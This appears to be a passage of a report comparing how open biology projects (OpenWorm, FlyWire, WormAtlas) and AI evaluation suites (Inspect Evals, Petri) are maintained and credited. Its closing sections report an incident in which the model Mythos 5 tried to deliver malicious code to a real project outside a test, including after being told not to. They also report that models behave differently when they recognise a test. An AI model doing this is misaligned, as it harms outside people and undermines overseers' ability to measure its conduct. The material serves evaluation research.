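| Nemaload | None | None | Apparently ended by 2014 |

Nemaload was an attempt to record the activity of the worm's neurons and reproduce it in a simulation. It began in 2011, and its founder had left for a job at Twitter by June 2014.

The explanation fits the worm resources and the abandoned simulations well. It fits EBRAINS less well, because EBRAINS already had thousands of users when the Commission turned it down. The number of users may have helped in the negotiations that followed, but the hundreds of millions that the EU had already spent presumably helped too.

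Blue Brain had a patient funder for 20 years and still closed, which is a reason not to rely on such a funder alone. EPFL says the mission was complete, in which case the closure was not a failure, but someone still needs to maintain the tools.

OpenWorm is the clearest exception, having lasted 15 years without meeting either condition. Leaving code online costs very little, and a few committed volunteers can keep a project alive for a long time, but OpenWorm's volunteers have not been able to keep all of its code working. The explanation therefore predicts which resources stay in good repair better than it predicts which ones merely survive.

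Funding may also lead to heavy use. The stock centre had 15 requests in its first year, so heavy use cannot be why the NIH first paid for it. Good service probably attracted users, who then gave the NIH a reason to continue. If so, a funder has to pay for some years before it can tell whether a resource is worth keeping. These cases are also few, and they are biased towards databases that lasted, because people write celebratory articles about those and seldom write about ones that closed.

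One cheap option for a project that is about to end is to give its data to an organisation that already has staff. White did this with the original microscope images from the worm wiring project, shipping eleven crates of prints, glass plates and notes to WormAtlas. Staff there turned them into the core of a searchable archive that now has over 80,000 images. Researchers still use them to revise the worm's wiring diagram.

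## How contributors are recruited, promoted and credited

Paid staff run WormAtlas and the worm stock centre. FlyWire and OpenWorm have also depended on people they did not employ, who could stop at any time. Fly laboratories corrected FlyWire's reconstructions of neurons because they wanted to publish papers about those neurons, so FlyWire's organisers had to decide who could publish what. OpenWorm has struggled to keep its volunteers, to whom it could offer little beyond experience, recognition and a few small stipends.

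### FlyWire's consent rule

Several laboratories may have corrected the same neuron in FlyWire. FlyWire requires anyone who wants to use an unpublished neuron in a talk or paper to first get agreement from every laboratory that identified the cell, made more than 10% of the edits to it, or judged it complete enough by the community's standards. The rule also covers people who trace the cell in other software using FlyWire's version as a guide.

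Suppose four laboratories have made 200 edits to one neuron:

| Laboratory | Edits | Share | Must agree because of its edits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 75% | Yes |
| B | 30 | 15% | Yes |
| C | 15 | 7.5% | No |
| D | 5 | 2.5% | No |

Under the edit rule alone, only A and B must agree. C must also agree if it identified the cell, and D must agree if it judged the cell complete. A laboratory can therefore have a say even if it made no edits.

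FlyWire's 10% threshold limits how many laboratories have to negotiate, since at most nine can each have made more than a tenth of the edits. But FlyWire does not specify whether to count edits for each neuron or across the whole paper. Suppose a paper covers ten neurons with 200 edits each, and one laboratory made 30 edits, all to the same neuron. It made 15% of the edits to that neuron but only 1.5% of the total.

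A laboratory may ask for co-authorship or an acknowledgement in return for agreeing. FlyWire advises that a few hours or days of work may not justify authorship, while many days or months most likely would. At FlyWire's average of 79 seconds per edit, A's 150 edits would have taken a little over three hours and B's 30 about 40 minutes. Both have a say over this neuron, but their edits to it alone give neither much claim to authorship.

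If a laboratory does not reply within a month, the person asking may treat the silence as consent. This probably prevents a lot of trouble, because researchers change jobs and stop answering old email. A laboratory can ask to block publication, but the other side can appeal to an advisory board, which considers the laboratories' research interests and relative contributions.

Authors must publish a list of the neurons they used, with an identifier for each neuron and the coordinates of a point in it. After that, anyone may use the published version without asking, as long as they cite it. If someone edits the neuron, the consent rule applies again to the edited version.

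All this relies on FlyWire's edit history, which records who made each change. Counting edits is a crude measure, because joining a whole missing branch counts the same as adding a twig. Giving a say to whoever identified the cell helps a little, since identifying a cell takes expertise but no edits.

The consent rule doesn't benefit the people who built the tools, but FlyWire's *Credits* lists them by task, from aligning the images to testing the proofreading software. FlyWire asks anyone who publishes with the data to thank the Princeton team and to cite both FlyWire's own paper and the 2018 paper that released the images.

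### Two other ways to share credit

The FANC community, which mapped the female fly's nerve cord, based credit on announced projects instead of edits. Under Phelps and Mark's guidelines, a laboratory gets priority by announcing a project, but this is only "preliminary ownership". It gets "full ownership" when it finishes and posts a second announcement, which need not reveal the findings. If it gives up, its claim lapses. The guidelines discourage running several projects at once, which makes it harder to reserve neurons and then neglect them.

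Before using unpublished neurons, a researcher needs agreement from the head of every laboratory whose announced project contributed to them. In the example above, suppose C had announced a project on the neuron, while A made its 150 edits browsing for interesting cells. The researcher would need C's agreement but not A's. Phelps and Mark warn members not to expect authorship for such exploratory work.

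There is no deadline for replies. If the laboratories cannot agree, a committee of three decides, and its two permanent members step aside when their own laboratories are involved. The committee looks at who failed to communicate, who identified the neuron and how long the work took. A laboratory that spent six months on a project might be able to keep others away from the data until it publishes, but one that spent a few days can't expect to. Laboratories that repeatedly end up in arbitration can lose access.

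FANC's organisers also used authorship to reward the people who built its tools. From July 2021, a laboratory could submit a paper before the organisers had released theirs if the new data were not the paper's main focus and the laboratory added 17 named people as authors. Authorship gave those people more credit than an acknowledgement would have, but readers can learn little from such a long list about who did what.

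The zebrafish map's *Open Access Policy* is much simpler. Researchers can publish independent findings without getting anyone's consent or adding the map's makers as authors, but they must cite the main paper. They are asked to acknowledge other people's proofreading only when it was substantial and central to the result.

| | FlyWire | FANC | Zebrafish map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree before publication | Laboratories that identified the cell, made over 10% of edits or judged it complete | Laboratories whose announced projects contributed | Nobody |
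| If a laboratory does not reply | Counts as consent after a month | No time limit | Does not matter |
| What the rules encourage | Correcting and identifying cells | Announcing plans early and finishing them | Use by outsiders |

The zebrafish policy is the easiest for a newcomer to follow, but it offers little reward for correcting neurons, so it suits a project that can pay for most of its proofreading. Even FlyWire, with its stronger incentives, relied mostly on professionals. The three projects differ in too many ways for their results to show which rule works best.

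### OpenWorm's applicants and badges

OpenWorm's co-founders, Giovanni Idili and Stephen Larson, began working together when Idili answered a call for volunteers. According to OpenWorm's history, Larson had been recruiting for a different project, a platform called the Whole Brain Catalog.

Volunteers now start by filling in a form to get an invitation to OpenWorm's Slack workspace. They then choose a task on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, claim it in a comment and submit their work, according to the project's community page.

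OpenWorm's *Contributor Progression Model (The Graduated Access System)* (2026) reports 940 applications between 2013 and 2026. Of the applicants, 340 (36%) had no experience in biology. More than 500 knew Python. Many of them could probably have written good code but would have needed help understanding what it was supposed to simulate.

Since 2016 OpenWorm has also awarded online badges, and 162 people have registered for them. To earn the most popular one, a person must install the simulation, run it, run it again for twice as long, and upload a picture of each result.

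| Badge | People who earned it |
|---|---|
| Ran the simulation | 79 |
| Finished the neuron tutorial | 17 |
| Explored the muscle simulation | 9 |
| Built the muscle simulation | 2 |
| "Hacked" the muscle simulation | 12 |

These figures are separate counts, not one cohort followed over time, although OpenWorm presents them as a funnel. Twelve people hacked the muscle simulation but only two had built it, which would be impossible if everyone had passed through the stages in order. Few people took up the harder tasks, and the figures do not show how many of the original 79 were among them.

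They also leave out people who finished the work but never received a badge. OpenWorm's *AI Agents for Community Scaling* reports that about 18 people submitted evidence for the simulation badge during a dormant period, but only 8 received it, because nobody was there to award the rest. Another 391 people applied to join from 2019 to 2025, when OpenWorm had no active recruitment or onboarding, and received no response.

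### Why everything goes through the founder

OpenWorm attributes much of this to its dependence on one person, who ends up mentoring newcomers and making or approving most design decisions. A rough calculation gives an idea of the load. If λ people arrive each year and each needs help for W years, the average number who need help at any time is

N = λ · W

OpenWorm received 940 applications over about 13 years, or 72 a year, and expects a beginner to take one to three months to become a junior contributor. At two months each, about 12 beginners would be in training at any one time. Many applicants would drop out sooner, so the real number would be lower, but even six would be a lot for someone who also runs the project.

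The existing rules do not spread this work. Under OpenWorm's *Membership*, anyone who makes one meaningful contribution is a contributor for life. To become a core member, a person must contribute regularly for three months, attend at least four online meetings and win a majority vote of the core members. Core members can vote on decisions in meetings, but the rules don't make any of them responsible for a particular part of the code.

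In February 2026 OpenWorm proposed a ladder of ranks for contributors. It was modelled partly on the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source programs, and on how hospitals give trainee doctors more independence as they learn.

| Level | Title | May do | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Observer | Read the code and ask questions | Sign up |
| 1 | Apprentice | Fix documentation and improve tests | Three of four introductory tasks |
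| 2 | Junior Contributor | Propose changes to selected parts | Five accepted contributions and three badges |
| 3 | Contributor | Review and merge other people's changes to one part | Three months of good work and a nomination from level 4 |
| 4 | Senior Contributor | Decide how one part should work | Experience of mentoring and design, and the founder's approval |
| 5 | Founder or steering group | Set the direction and settle conflicts | Rare invitation |

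Experienced people can skip the introductory tasks. For example, a researcher who has simulated ion channels for five years would explain the theory briefly instead of completing the tutorial. Anyone at level 3 or 4 who contributes nothing for six months drops back to level 2. OpenWorm rejected promotion by length of service. It rejected elections for now, but would reconsider them if it had more than 50 active contributors.

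The ladder requires a level 4 maintainer for each of seven parts: the neural circuit, body physics, muscles, data, validation, integration and visualisation. OpenWorm lists all seven posts as "TBD" and calls the founder's ownership of unassigned parts "unsustainable". Some of the posts may already be filled in practice, because OpenWorm proposes level 4 in the same document for three people who already lead parts of the work. But a person needs a nomination from level 4 to reach level 3, so the founder will have to make the first promotions.

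OpenWorm calls the integration maintainer a "critical hire", yet its contributor ranks are unpaid. Even small payments have helped in the past. OpenWorm reports that Austin Klein completed a major update of the simulation stack on one of its studentships, which offer small stipends.

OpenWorm also wants to email all 940 past applicants and offer them tasks that match their skills. It hopes 5%, or 47 people, will become active, which would be more than it has ever had at once. It gives no evidence for the 5%, and some applicants have waited years for a reply. If the campaign succeeds before anyone fills the maintainer posts, the founder will have 47 more people to mentor.

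### Writing decisions down

OpenWorm has usually settled design questions in Slack discussions, GitHub debates and private conversations. People forget the reasons, so newcomers propose ideas that the project has already rejected. OpenWorm's *Decision Process (How Design Decisions Are Made)* would require a written design document for any major change, such as one that affects several parts or would be hard to reverse. Bug fixes and small adjustments would not need one.

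Suppose someone wants to replace NEURON, the program that runs the neural simulation, with a faster one called Brian2. They would write a document giving the reason for the change, the alternatives and a way to check that Brian2 reproduces the old results. Other contributors would discuss it in public, and then the neural circuit maintainer would decide. If a change affected several parts, their maintainers would have to agree, and the founder would settle any dispute. Once accepted, the document would be binding until another replaced it.

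OpenWorm chose its system over regular voting because it believes a vote tends to end discussion too early. The programming languages Rust and Python use similar systems.

Recording the alternatives should save time no matter who makes the decision. But the process cannot relieve the founder yet, because the neural circuit maintainer in the example does not exist. OpenWorm also recommends 1,000 to 2,000 words for each document, but the 29 it has written average about 12 pages and total about 350, which could take a volunteer most of a weekend to read.

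### The plan to admit AI agents

OpenWorm plans to run three AI agents, which would welcome newcomers, check proposed changes and summarise activity for the founder. It also wants to let the public send their own AI agents to work on the simulation, under rules in its *AI-Native Contributor Model* (2026). The idea came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026.

A person would tell their agent to contribute, and the agent would register with that person as its sponsor. It would start at level 0 and claim tasks suited to its level. When it submitted a change, OpenWorm's reviewing agent, Mind-of-a-Worm, would check the change and could send it back up to three times. A human at level 3 or above would then have to approve the change before it entered the shared code.

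Agents could rise to level 3 and review the work of lower ranks, but they could not merge changes, approve design documents or vote. Only humans could reach level 4, because OpenWorm wants people to remain accountable for design decisions. Each agent could submit up to five changes a day, and OpenWorm would suspend an agent that repeatedly submitted work that did not match its description. Agents could not be authors of scientific papers, but the acknowledgements would have to name them and their sponsors.

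Each change would come with a summary written at the sponsor's level. A child might read that the agent had connected two brain cells that make the worm back up. If Mind-of-a-Worm found the summary accurate, the sponsor would earn a badge such as "I Understand Neurons". This tests the agent's ability to explain neurons, and the sponsor could earn the badge without reading the explanation. A short quiz would be a better test of what the sponsor understood.

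### What has happened since

Very little of this was running by the end of May 2026. OpenWorm had expected the first parts of its own agents between April and June. Its status page still describes them as "in development". It lists the agents as not deployed and the Slack and GitHub connections as not configured.

The public register of outside agents contains a single set of changes and has the status "Bootstrapping". It was last updated on 17 April, according to OpenWorm's repository list, although work on the worm's body, neural simulation and documentation continued in May. OpenWorm now requires each sponsor to be a contributor at level 3 or above. This is stricter than the original plan and rules out the schoolchildren and beginners whom the plan was meant to attract. A human at level 4 or above must approve each registration, and for now that probably means the founder.

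OpenWorm is inconsistent about whether its rules are in force. It labels both the ladder and the AI policy "Active" at the top of the page, but at the bottom it describes them as proposals that still need approval. In its introduction to these pages, OpenWorm describes the project as "evolving toward" the whole framework.

OpenWorm has already published a set of "Skills", which are instructions that volunteers can give to AI coding agents on their own computers. This lets volunteers use AI to prepare a contribution without registering an agent.

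### Whether agents solve the labour shortage

OpenWorm argues that volunteers are scarce and get tired, while agents can work all day and supply the knowledge of biology that many programmers lack. The project needs people to copy measurements from old papers into usable files, which it estimates will take 18 hours for the first phase, and to repair the broken software that analyses the worm's movement. AI agents can now do much of this work. Running OpenWorm's three helper agents should be cheap, at an estimated $62 to $175 a month.

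Agents can also do a great deal of scientific analysis. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* describes a project with PerturbAI and Scripps Research in which agents searched data from millions of brain cells for promising research ideas. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* puts the number of agents at 1,946. Human experts judged a sample of the agents' reports without knowing their source. The ideas still need laboratory tests.

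That last step is where the objection comes in. Once agents do the routine work, the limit becomes the number of people who can tell whether the work is right. If P is the number of changes submitted each month, H the hours that reviewers have, t the hours each review takes and q the share they accept, then

accepted changes per month = q · min(P, H/t)

If OpenWorm's reviewers had ten hours a month and needed half an hour per change, they could review 20 changes a month. At the 60% acceptance rate that OpenWorm hopes to exceed, they would accept 12, whether the agents submitted 20 changes or 2,000. If Mind-of-a-Worm halved the time per review, they could accept 24. Once there are enough submissions to fill the reviewers' time, helping the reviewers is therefore more useful than adding agents.

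OpenWorm's limits would not prevent a flood of submissions. The project hopes for 50 to 100 agents within six months of launch and 20 to 30 submissions a month. Under its limits, 50 agents making five changes a day each could submit 7,500 in a 30-day month. The satirical website *Clawtoberfest* already invites people to point an agent at "the public internet and walk away".

OpenWorm's history supports the objection. Roughly ten people did the work for their simulation badges but never received them, and all they needed was someone to look at a few pictures. Mind-of-a-Worm could have done that, and AI helpers could also have answered the 391 people who applied during the quiet years. OpenWorm cites the data program Apache Superset, where an AI assistant cut the typical wait for a response from two days to less than five minutes.

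Scientific mistakes are harder to catch. Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues built a simulated fly with a worm's brain, and it walked realistically, so neither a reviewer watching the video nor a test of its walking would have found the fault. OpenWorm requires code from agents to pass the same validation tests as code from people, but it has not yet written the scripts for those tests. Until it does, someone who knows the worm well has to check each change to the biology, and OpenWorm has very few people who can do that.

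AI reviewers may take over more of this work as they improve, and OpenWorm could then relax its rule that a human must approve every change. They still could not supply recordings that nobody has made. For now, agents would be most useful writing the missing validation scripts, which would shorten every later review. Someone who understands worms would have to choose the measurements and pass marks. That is the validation maintainer's job, one of the seven vacant posts.

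## Shared evaluation suites for AI models

OpenWorm has a plan for its validation tests but hardly any working scripts. By contrast, the largest open collection of tests for AI models held more than 120 working evaluations by May 2026, more than its maintainers could look after in one package.

### How one evaluation runs

The collection is called Inspect Evals. It runs on Inspect, an open framework created by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. AISI's introduction to the framework, *Inspect*, lists built-in components for prompting, tool use, long conversations and grading by another AI model.

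UK AISI defines three main components of an Inspect evaluation. The dataset is usually a table with an input column for the prompt and a target column for the right answer or grading guidance. The solver turns an input into an answer through a chain of steps, which in the simplest case is just sending the prompt to the AI model. The scorer then compares the answer with the target.

If the AI model can run commands, the evaluation also needs a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where mistakes do no damage. One example from UK AISI is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the AI model must find a piece of text, the flag, hidden on a computer. Inspect reads a challenge from the dataset and opens a Docker container as the sandbox. The solver gives the AI model its instructions and two tools, one for running commands and one for keeping a to-do list. The AI model runs a command, reads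 the result and chooses the next one. It may submit up to three answers, and the scorer checks whether the answer contains the flag. The code that defines this evaluation is about 20 lines long.

Inspect saves a log of each run. Researchers need to read at least some of these logs, because a score of zero can mean that the AI model couldn't find the flag or that a broken tool made the task impossible.

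An Inspect task definition doesn't name a particular AI model, so the same test works on a company's hosted model or an open-weight model. SciUnit separates tests from simulations in the same way. This convenience has attracted users. UK AISI reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, gave up its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. It also counts more than 240 contributors to Inspect.

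### From reviewed code to a register

UK AISI started Inspect Evals in 2024 with London-based Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute to stop many organisations from each writing their own version of the same test. By the launch, UK AISI had already accepted evaluations from over a dozen users.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the maintainers used to take in new work. They organised volunteers into five-week cohorts, with one project manager for five to ten engineers. Each volunteer wrote a plan, had it reviewed, and rebuilt a published evaluation in Inspect. Volunteers checked each other's work in pairs. Finally, they ran a leading AI model on the new version and compared its score with the published one. If the two differed by more than 5%, somebody had to investigate. Differences this large were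 fairly common, because papers tend to leave out settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the AI model's answers are.

Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains why the maintainers stopped accepting code on 8 May 2026. The collection then had over 120 evaluations containing more than 200 tasks. Each evaluation needed particular versions of other software to keep its results the same, but those versions conflicted when all the evaluations shared one package. Thorough review also discouraged contributions and took more time than the maintainers had.

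New evaluations now stay in their authors' own repositories. To list one in Inspect Evals, a contributor submits a short file that points to an exact commit, which is a saved state of the code. Inspect Evals then automatically checks that the repository is public, the commit exists and the name is free. For new entries and significant changes, the AI model Claude also checks that the task exists and has a dataset and a scorer, that the description is accurate, and that the code doesn't steal passwords or mine cryptocurrency. Human maintainers can overrule Claude's objections.

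Most of the old quality requirements are now recommendations. The maintainers plan to show users which standards each evaluation meets and let them decide how much each one matters. This is a reasonable way to handle volume, but it leaves the checking to users, who were already complaining about having to do it.

Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* requires evaluations still in the central collection to get a new version number whenever a change could affect the results or how people run the task. To update an entry in the register, an author points it to a newer commit, and the maintainers notify everyone listed as responsible for the code before accepting the change.

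Procedures for retiring tests are less developed. The register's guide explains how to add and update an entry but not how to remove one. Inspect Evals prioritizes tests that are still hard for the best AI models, but it keeps older tests available after they have become easy. UK AISI's *Evals*, a catalogue of tests that run on Inspect, still includes HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems from 2021.

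### Who pays for upkeep

The code is in a UK government account on GitHub. AISI has paid Arcadia Impact to manage the collection since January 2025, and Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, supported the volunteer cohorts.

In a 2025 appeal on the funding site Manifund, Arcadia Impact said it had asked AISI for enough money to double its staff from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time people to three, but budget limits and a new tax requirement reduced them to 1.2. The contract for September to November was worth £53,000. Arcadia Impact expected to have only two-thirds of the engineering hours it needed to answer most bug reports and code submissions on time, so it asked for another $50,000.

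Donors funded the project. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, argued that a large funder should give it hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. The users included AISI itself, its American counterpart CAISI, and the evaluation group METR. The worm stock centre is also used heavily by important customers, but it has had decades of NIH support, while Arcadia Impact was raising money for the next three months.

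### EleutherAI's harness and BIG-bench

The open research group EleutherAI maintains an older framework, the Language Model Evaluation Harness. Contributors add tasks to one central repository, mostly as short configuration files with version numbers. The harness is particularly useful for open-weight models, because many of its tests use the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text, and companies often hide those probabilities.

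For a multiple-choice question q, the harness can calculate how likely the AI model is to produce each possible answer a, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

L(a) = Σₜ log P(aₜ | q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

The harness then picks the answer with the highest L. Longer answers tend to have lower totals, so it can also divide L by the answer's length. Suppose a one-word answer has L = −3 and a six-word answer has L = −6. The one-word answer has the higher total, but the six-word answer scores higher per word (−1 against −3). The same AI model can get the question right under one rule and wrong under the other.

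Such details have produced large differences in scores. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (2023), Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, compared three implementations of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Meta's LLaMA-65B scored about 64% on two of them and 49% on the version then in EleutherAI's harness. All three used the same questions but formatted them and chose the model's answers differently. EleutherAI later changed its version.

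A team led by Google published BIG-bench in 2022. Anyone could propose a task on GitHub, where other contributors reviewed it in public, and people whose tasks were accepted became authors of the paper. The published benchmark had 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions. Offering authorship was an effective way to get tasks written, but contributors earned it once, when their tasks were accepted, so it gave them no reason to fix those tasks later.

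The organisers also put a long, unique marker string in the task files and asked AI developers to exclude any document containing it from their training data. The marker is easy to add and makes filtering simple for developers who are willing to do it. It doesn't help if a developer doesn't filter, or if someone copies the questions to another website without the marker. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) left BIG-bench out of its results because parts of the benchmark had accidentally got into the training data.

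### Recording results

A score is hard to interpret without the test version, the settings and the date. Abbas and colleagues propose a shared database of trusted evaluation logs with provenance, partly because organisations waste money by rerunning each other's tests.

The register contains a small part of this. Authors can list results in a standard form that gives each measure, its value and the commit they tested. Readers can compare that commit with the one the register currently points to and see when a score belongs to older code. In 2026, the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study evaluations, began a broader effort called Every Eval Ever, which offers a common file format for results from different frameworks.

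Standard records would help with a problem in AISI's catalogue, which has two entries for SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks. Only one entry mentions hiding the code's history and blocking access to GitHub, where an AI model might find the solutions. Anyone who reports a SWE-bench Pro score should say which entry they used.

### How much a four-point gap means

An AI model's score is an estimate based on a limited number of items. If it gets a share p of n items right, the standard error is

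SE = √(p · (1 − p) / n)

With 200 items and a score of 80%, that is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. Suppose a second AI model scores 84%, with a standard error of 2.6 points. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(2.8² + 2.6²) ≈ 3.8 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about −3.5 to 11.5 points. The second model may be better, but the gap could easily be noise. Clearly distinguishing a four-point gap from noise would take about 700 items.

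When both AI models have answered the same questions, Abbas and colleagues recommend a more precise method that uses only the difference between the models on each question. It therefore doesn't matter that some questions are harder than others. If the models disagree on 20 of the 200 items, and the second is right on 14 of those and the first on six, the gap is still four points but its standard error falls to 2.2. The interval now runs from −0.3 to 8.3. If they disagree on only 12 items, and the second is right on ten of those, the interval is 0.7 to 7.3, and the second model is probably better.

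Asking each question several times helps less than one might expect. Repetition reduces the noise from an AI model's random answers but not the noise from having chosen only 200 questions. Write σᵢ² for the variance of repeated answers to question i, K for the number of repetitions and x̄ for an AI model's average score on a question. Extra repetitions stop being worthwhile once

mean(σᵢ²) / K ≪ Var(x̄)

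If the average variance within a question is 0.04 and the variance between questions is 0.12, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the standard error from 2.8 to 2.5 points but costs ten times as much.

Sampling error also weakens Inspect Evals' own check against published scores. To save money, volunteers often tested only 10–20% of the data. For a 200-item evaluation, that is at most 40 items, which gives a score of 80% a standard error of about six percentage points, so a correct copy could easily miss the 5% limit and a faulty one could pass.

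### Which of the biologists' practices are already in use

Evaluation suites have adopted more of these practices than OpenWorm has managed to put into operation.

| Practice | Do evaluation suites do it? |
|---|---|
| Verification tests of the code | Yes, in the central Inspect collection |
| Checks on where data came from | Partly |
| Checks that stored facts are right | Too seldom |
| Validation against real behaviour | Rarely |
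| Interface contracts | Yes, within each framework |
| Pinned versions | Yes, for the code in the register |
| Named maintainers | Yes, but with few firm duties |
| Credit for upkeep | Very little |

Inspect Evals requires tests for changes to any complicated part of an evaluation. UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* also requires a log showing that a person or a leading AI model can complete at least one item. The log is a good minimum requirement because it catches tasks that nobody could pass.

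To check provenance, Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* has reviewers look for code copied from elsewhere and compare it with a list of acknowledgements. For the register, authors are also expected to fix the versions of any outside files they use. But a correct link to a dataset doesn't guarantee that its answers are right, just as a valid PubMed number didn't show that an OpenWorm contributor had read the graph correctly.

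Benchmark answer keys often contain errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) reports that experts rechecked 5,700 questions, and estimates that about 6.5% contained errors. Once AI models score above 90%, an error rate that high can matter more than the differences between their scores. Scoring rules can also be faulty, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because some requests were impossible and the scorer accepted an empty reply.

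Even a simple count, like OpenWorm's test for 302 neurons, would find discrepancies worth checking in AISI's catalogue. The catalogue lists 728 items for DevOps-Gym, whose description mentions 729, 23 for PaperBench, which is described as covering 20 papers, and one for MLE-bench, which draws on 75 competitions. Extra practice items or a different way of counting may explain these differences, but a user can't tell from the listing.

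The biggest gap is validation, which would compare a model's score with what the model does in real use. When volunteers reproduce a published score, they are doing verification, which shows that two programs agree. To validate a programming test, a company could check whether higher-scoring models also complete more of its engineers' ordinary work. Tests for misbehaviour are harder to validate because serious cases should be rare, and the people who see them may not be free to publish them.

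Interface contracts work better. Contributors must declare every registered task to Inspect in the same way, and an automatic check rejects entries with missing fields. The contracts don't cover outside software, though. Arcadia Impact reports that a new version of a Hugging Face library stopped some evaluations from running, and that other changes can alter results without anyone noticing. Pinning dependencies to exact versions would prevent much of this. OpenWorm's build still fetched the latest code from a named branch, whereas the register requires one exact commit. Nobody outside the company that owns a hosted AI model can pin it, and the company may change or withdraw it.

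The register can name maintainers for each entry, whereas OpenWorm's seven posts are marked "TBD". But naming people doesn't oblige them to answer. It could help to adopt a rule like FlyWire's one-month limit and mark an entry as unmaintained if its maintainer ignored a serious bug report for a month.

Evaluation suites have borrowed least from open biology projects in how they credit contributors. Arcadia Impact says there are too few incentives for the slow work of quality assurance. It pays contractors to do some of this work, which is probably more dependable than offering authorship. Counting accepted repairs, as FlyWire counts edits, would at least give volunteers a record of their contributions to the rest.

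### Petri and tests that change as they run

A fixed list of questions is a poor way to find out how an AI model behaves over a long task. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that capability evaluations measure what a model can do, while alignment evaluations must establish whether it will misbehave.

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is an open tool for the second kind of test. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario, called a seed, and one AI model, the auditor, acts it out for the model under test, the target. The auditor plays the user and makes up the results of the target's tool calls. According to Anthropic, it can also go back to an earlier point and try something else. A third AI model, the judge, scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception, flattery or helping with harmful requests.

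Using one AI model as the auditor and another as the judge makes new tests very easy to write, because researchers no longer have to build every environment by hand. The two models together are also the measuring instrument, so replacing either one may change the scores even if the target stays the same. A useful record therefore has to name the auditor, the judge and the target.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company transferred Petri's development in May 2026 to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that specialises in evaluations. Anthropic wanted the results to be seen as neutral, which is hard when a company owns the test used on its own products. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the tool as a collaboration with AISI's Red Team and offers over 170 seeds. Meridian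 Labs also works on Inspect, so Anthropic, like White when he sent his microscope images to WormAtlas, chose an organisation that already maintained related resources.

### When the AI model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, which is not a problem with worms, makes the results of all these tests harder to interpret.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concerns a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, during which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test. No harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode without internet access. They summarised the run up to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, so that an AI model could continue from that point. To this summary they added up to 16 pieces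 of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the AI model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when left to continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. Five other AI models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. An evaluation that only asks an AI model what it would do can therefore be badly misleading.

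The researchers next used Petri to run eight AI models through 100 new scenarios and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' written reasoning for signs that the models had realized the scenarios were staged.

| AI model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
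| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

An AI model that thinks the targets are fake may attack more readily than it would in real life, so the test could overstate the danger. This complicates the result for GPT-6 Astra, although its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. If a model instead suspects that its alignment is being tested, it may hold back, which could make it look safer than it is.

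Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, though the model identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Newer Anthropic models suspected a test much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests.

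A simple equation shows how much this can hide. Let a be the share of runs in which the AI model recognises the test, v its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and u its rate in the others. The observed rate is

R = a · v + (1 − a) · u

If the AI model never misbehaves when it recognises the test, then v = 0 and u = R / (1 − a). With an observed rate of 1% and recognition in 80% of runs, the rate in unrecognised runs is 5%. If 100 runs show no misbehaviour, only the 20 unrecognised ones are informative, and they are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The calculation also assumes that researchers know a. They usually estimate it from the AI model's written reasoning, which may not mention that the model recognised the test.

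More realistic tests can lower a. Dish, an add-on to Petri, runs the target with the same instructions and surrounding software that it would have in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports that none of the models tested could reliably tell its test runs from real use, so realism was achievable in spring 2026, at least in a limited set of scenarios. But AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its replay of the July incident because the model was too aware of the simulated setup, so test designers have to keep making their tests more realistic.

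Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even when the AI model says the situation is fake. Mythos 5 gave that excuse in a case involving a real person. Good behaviour deserves much less weight when the model suspects the situation is fake.

### Private tests and regular renewal

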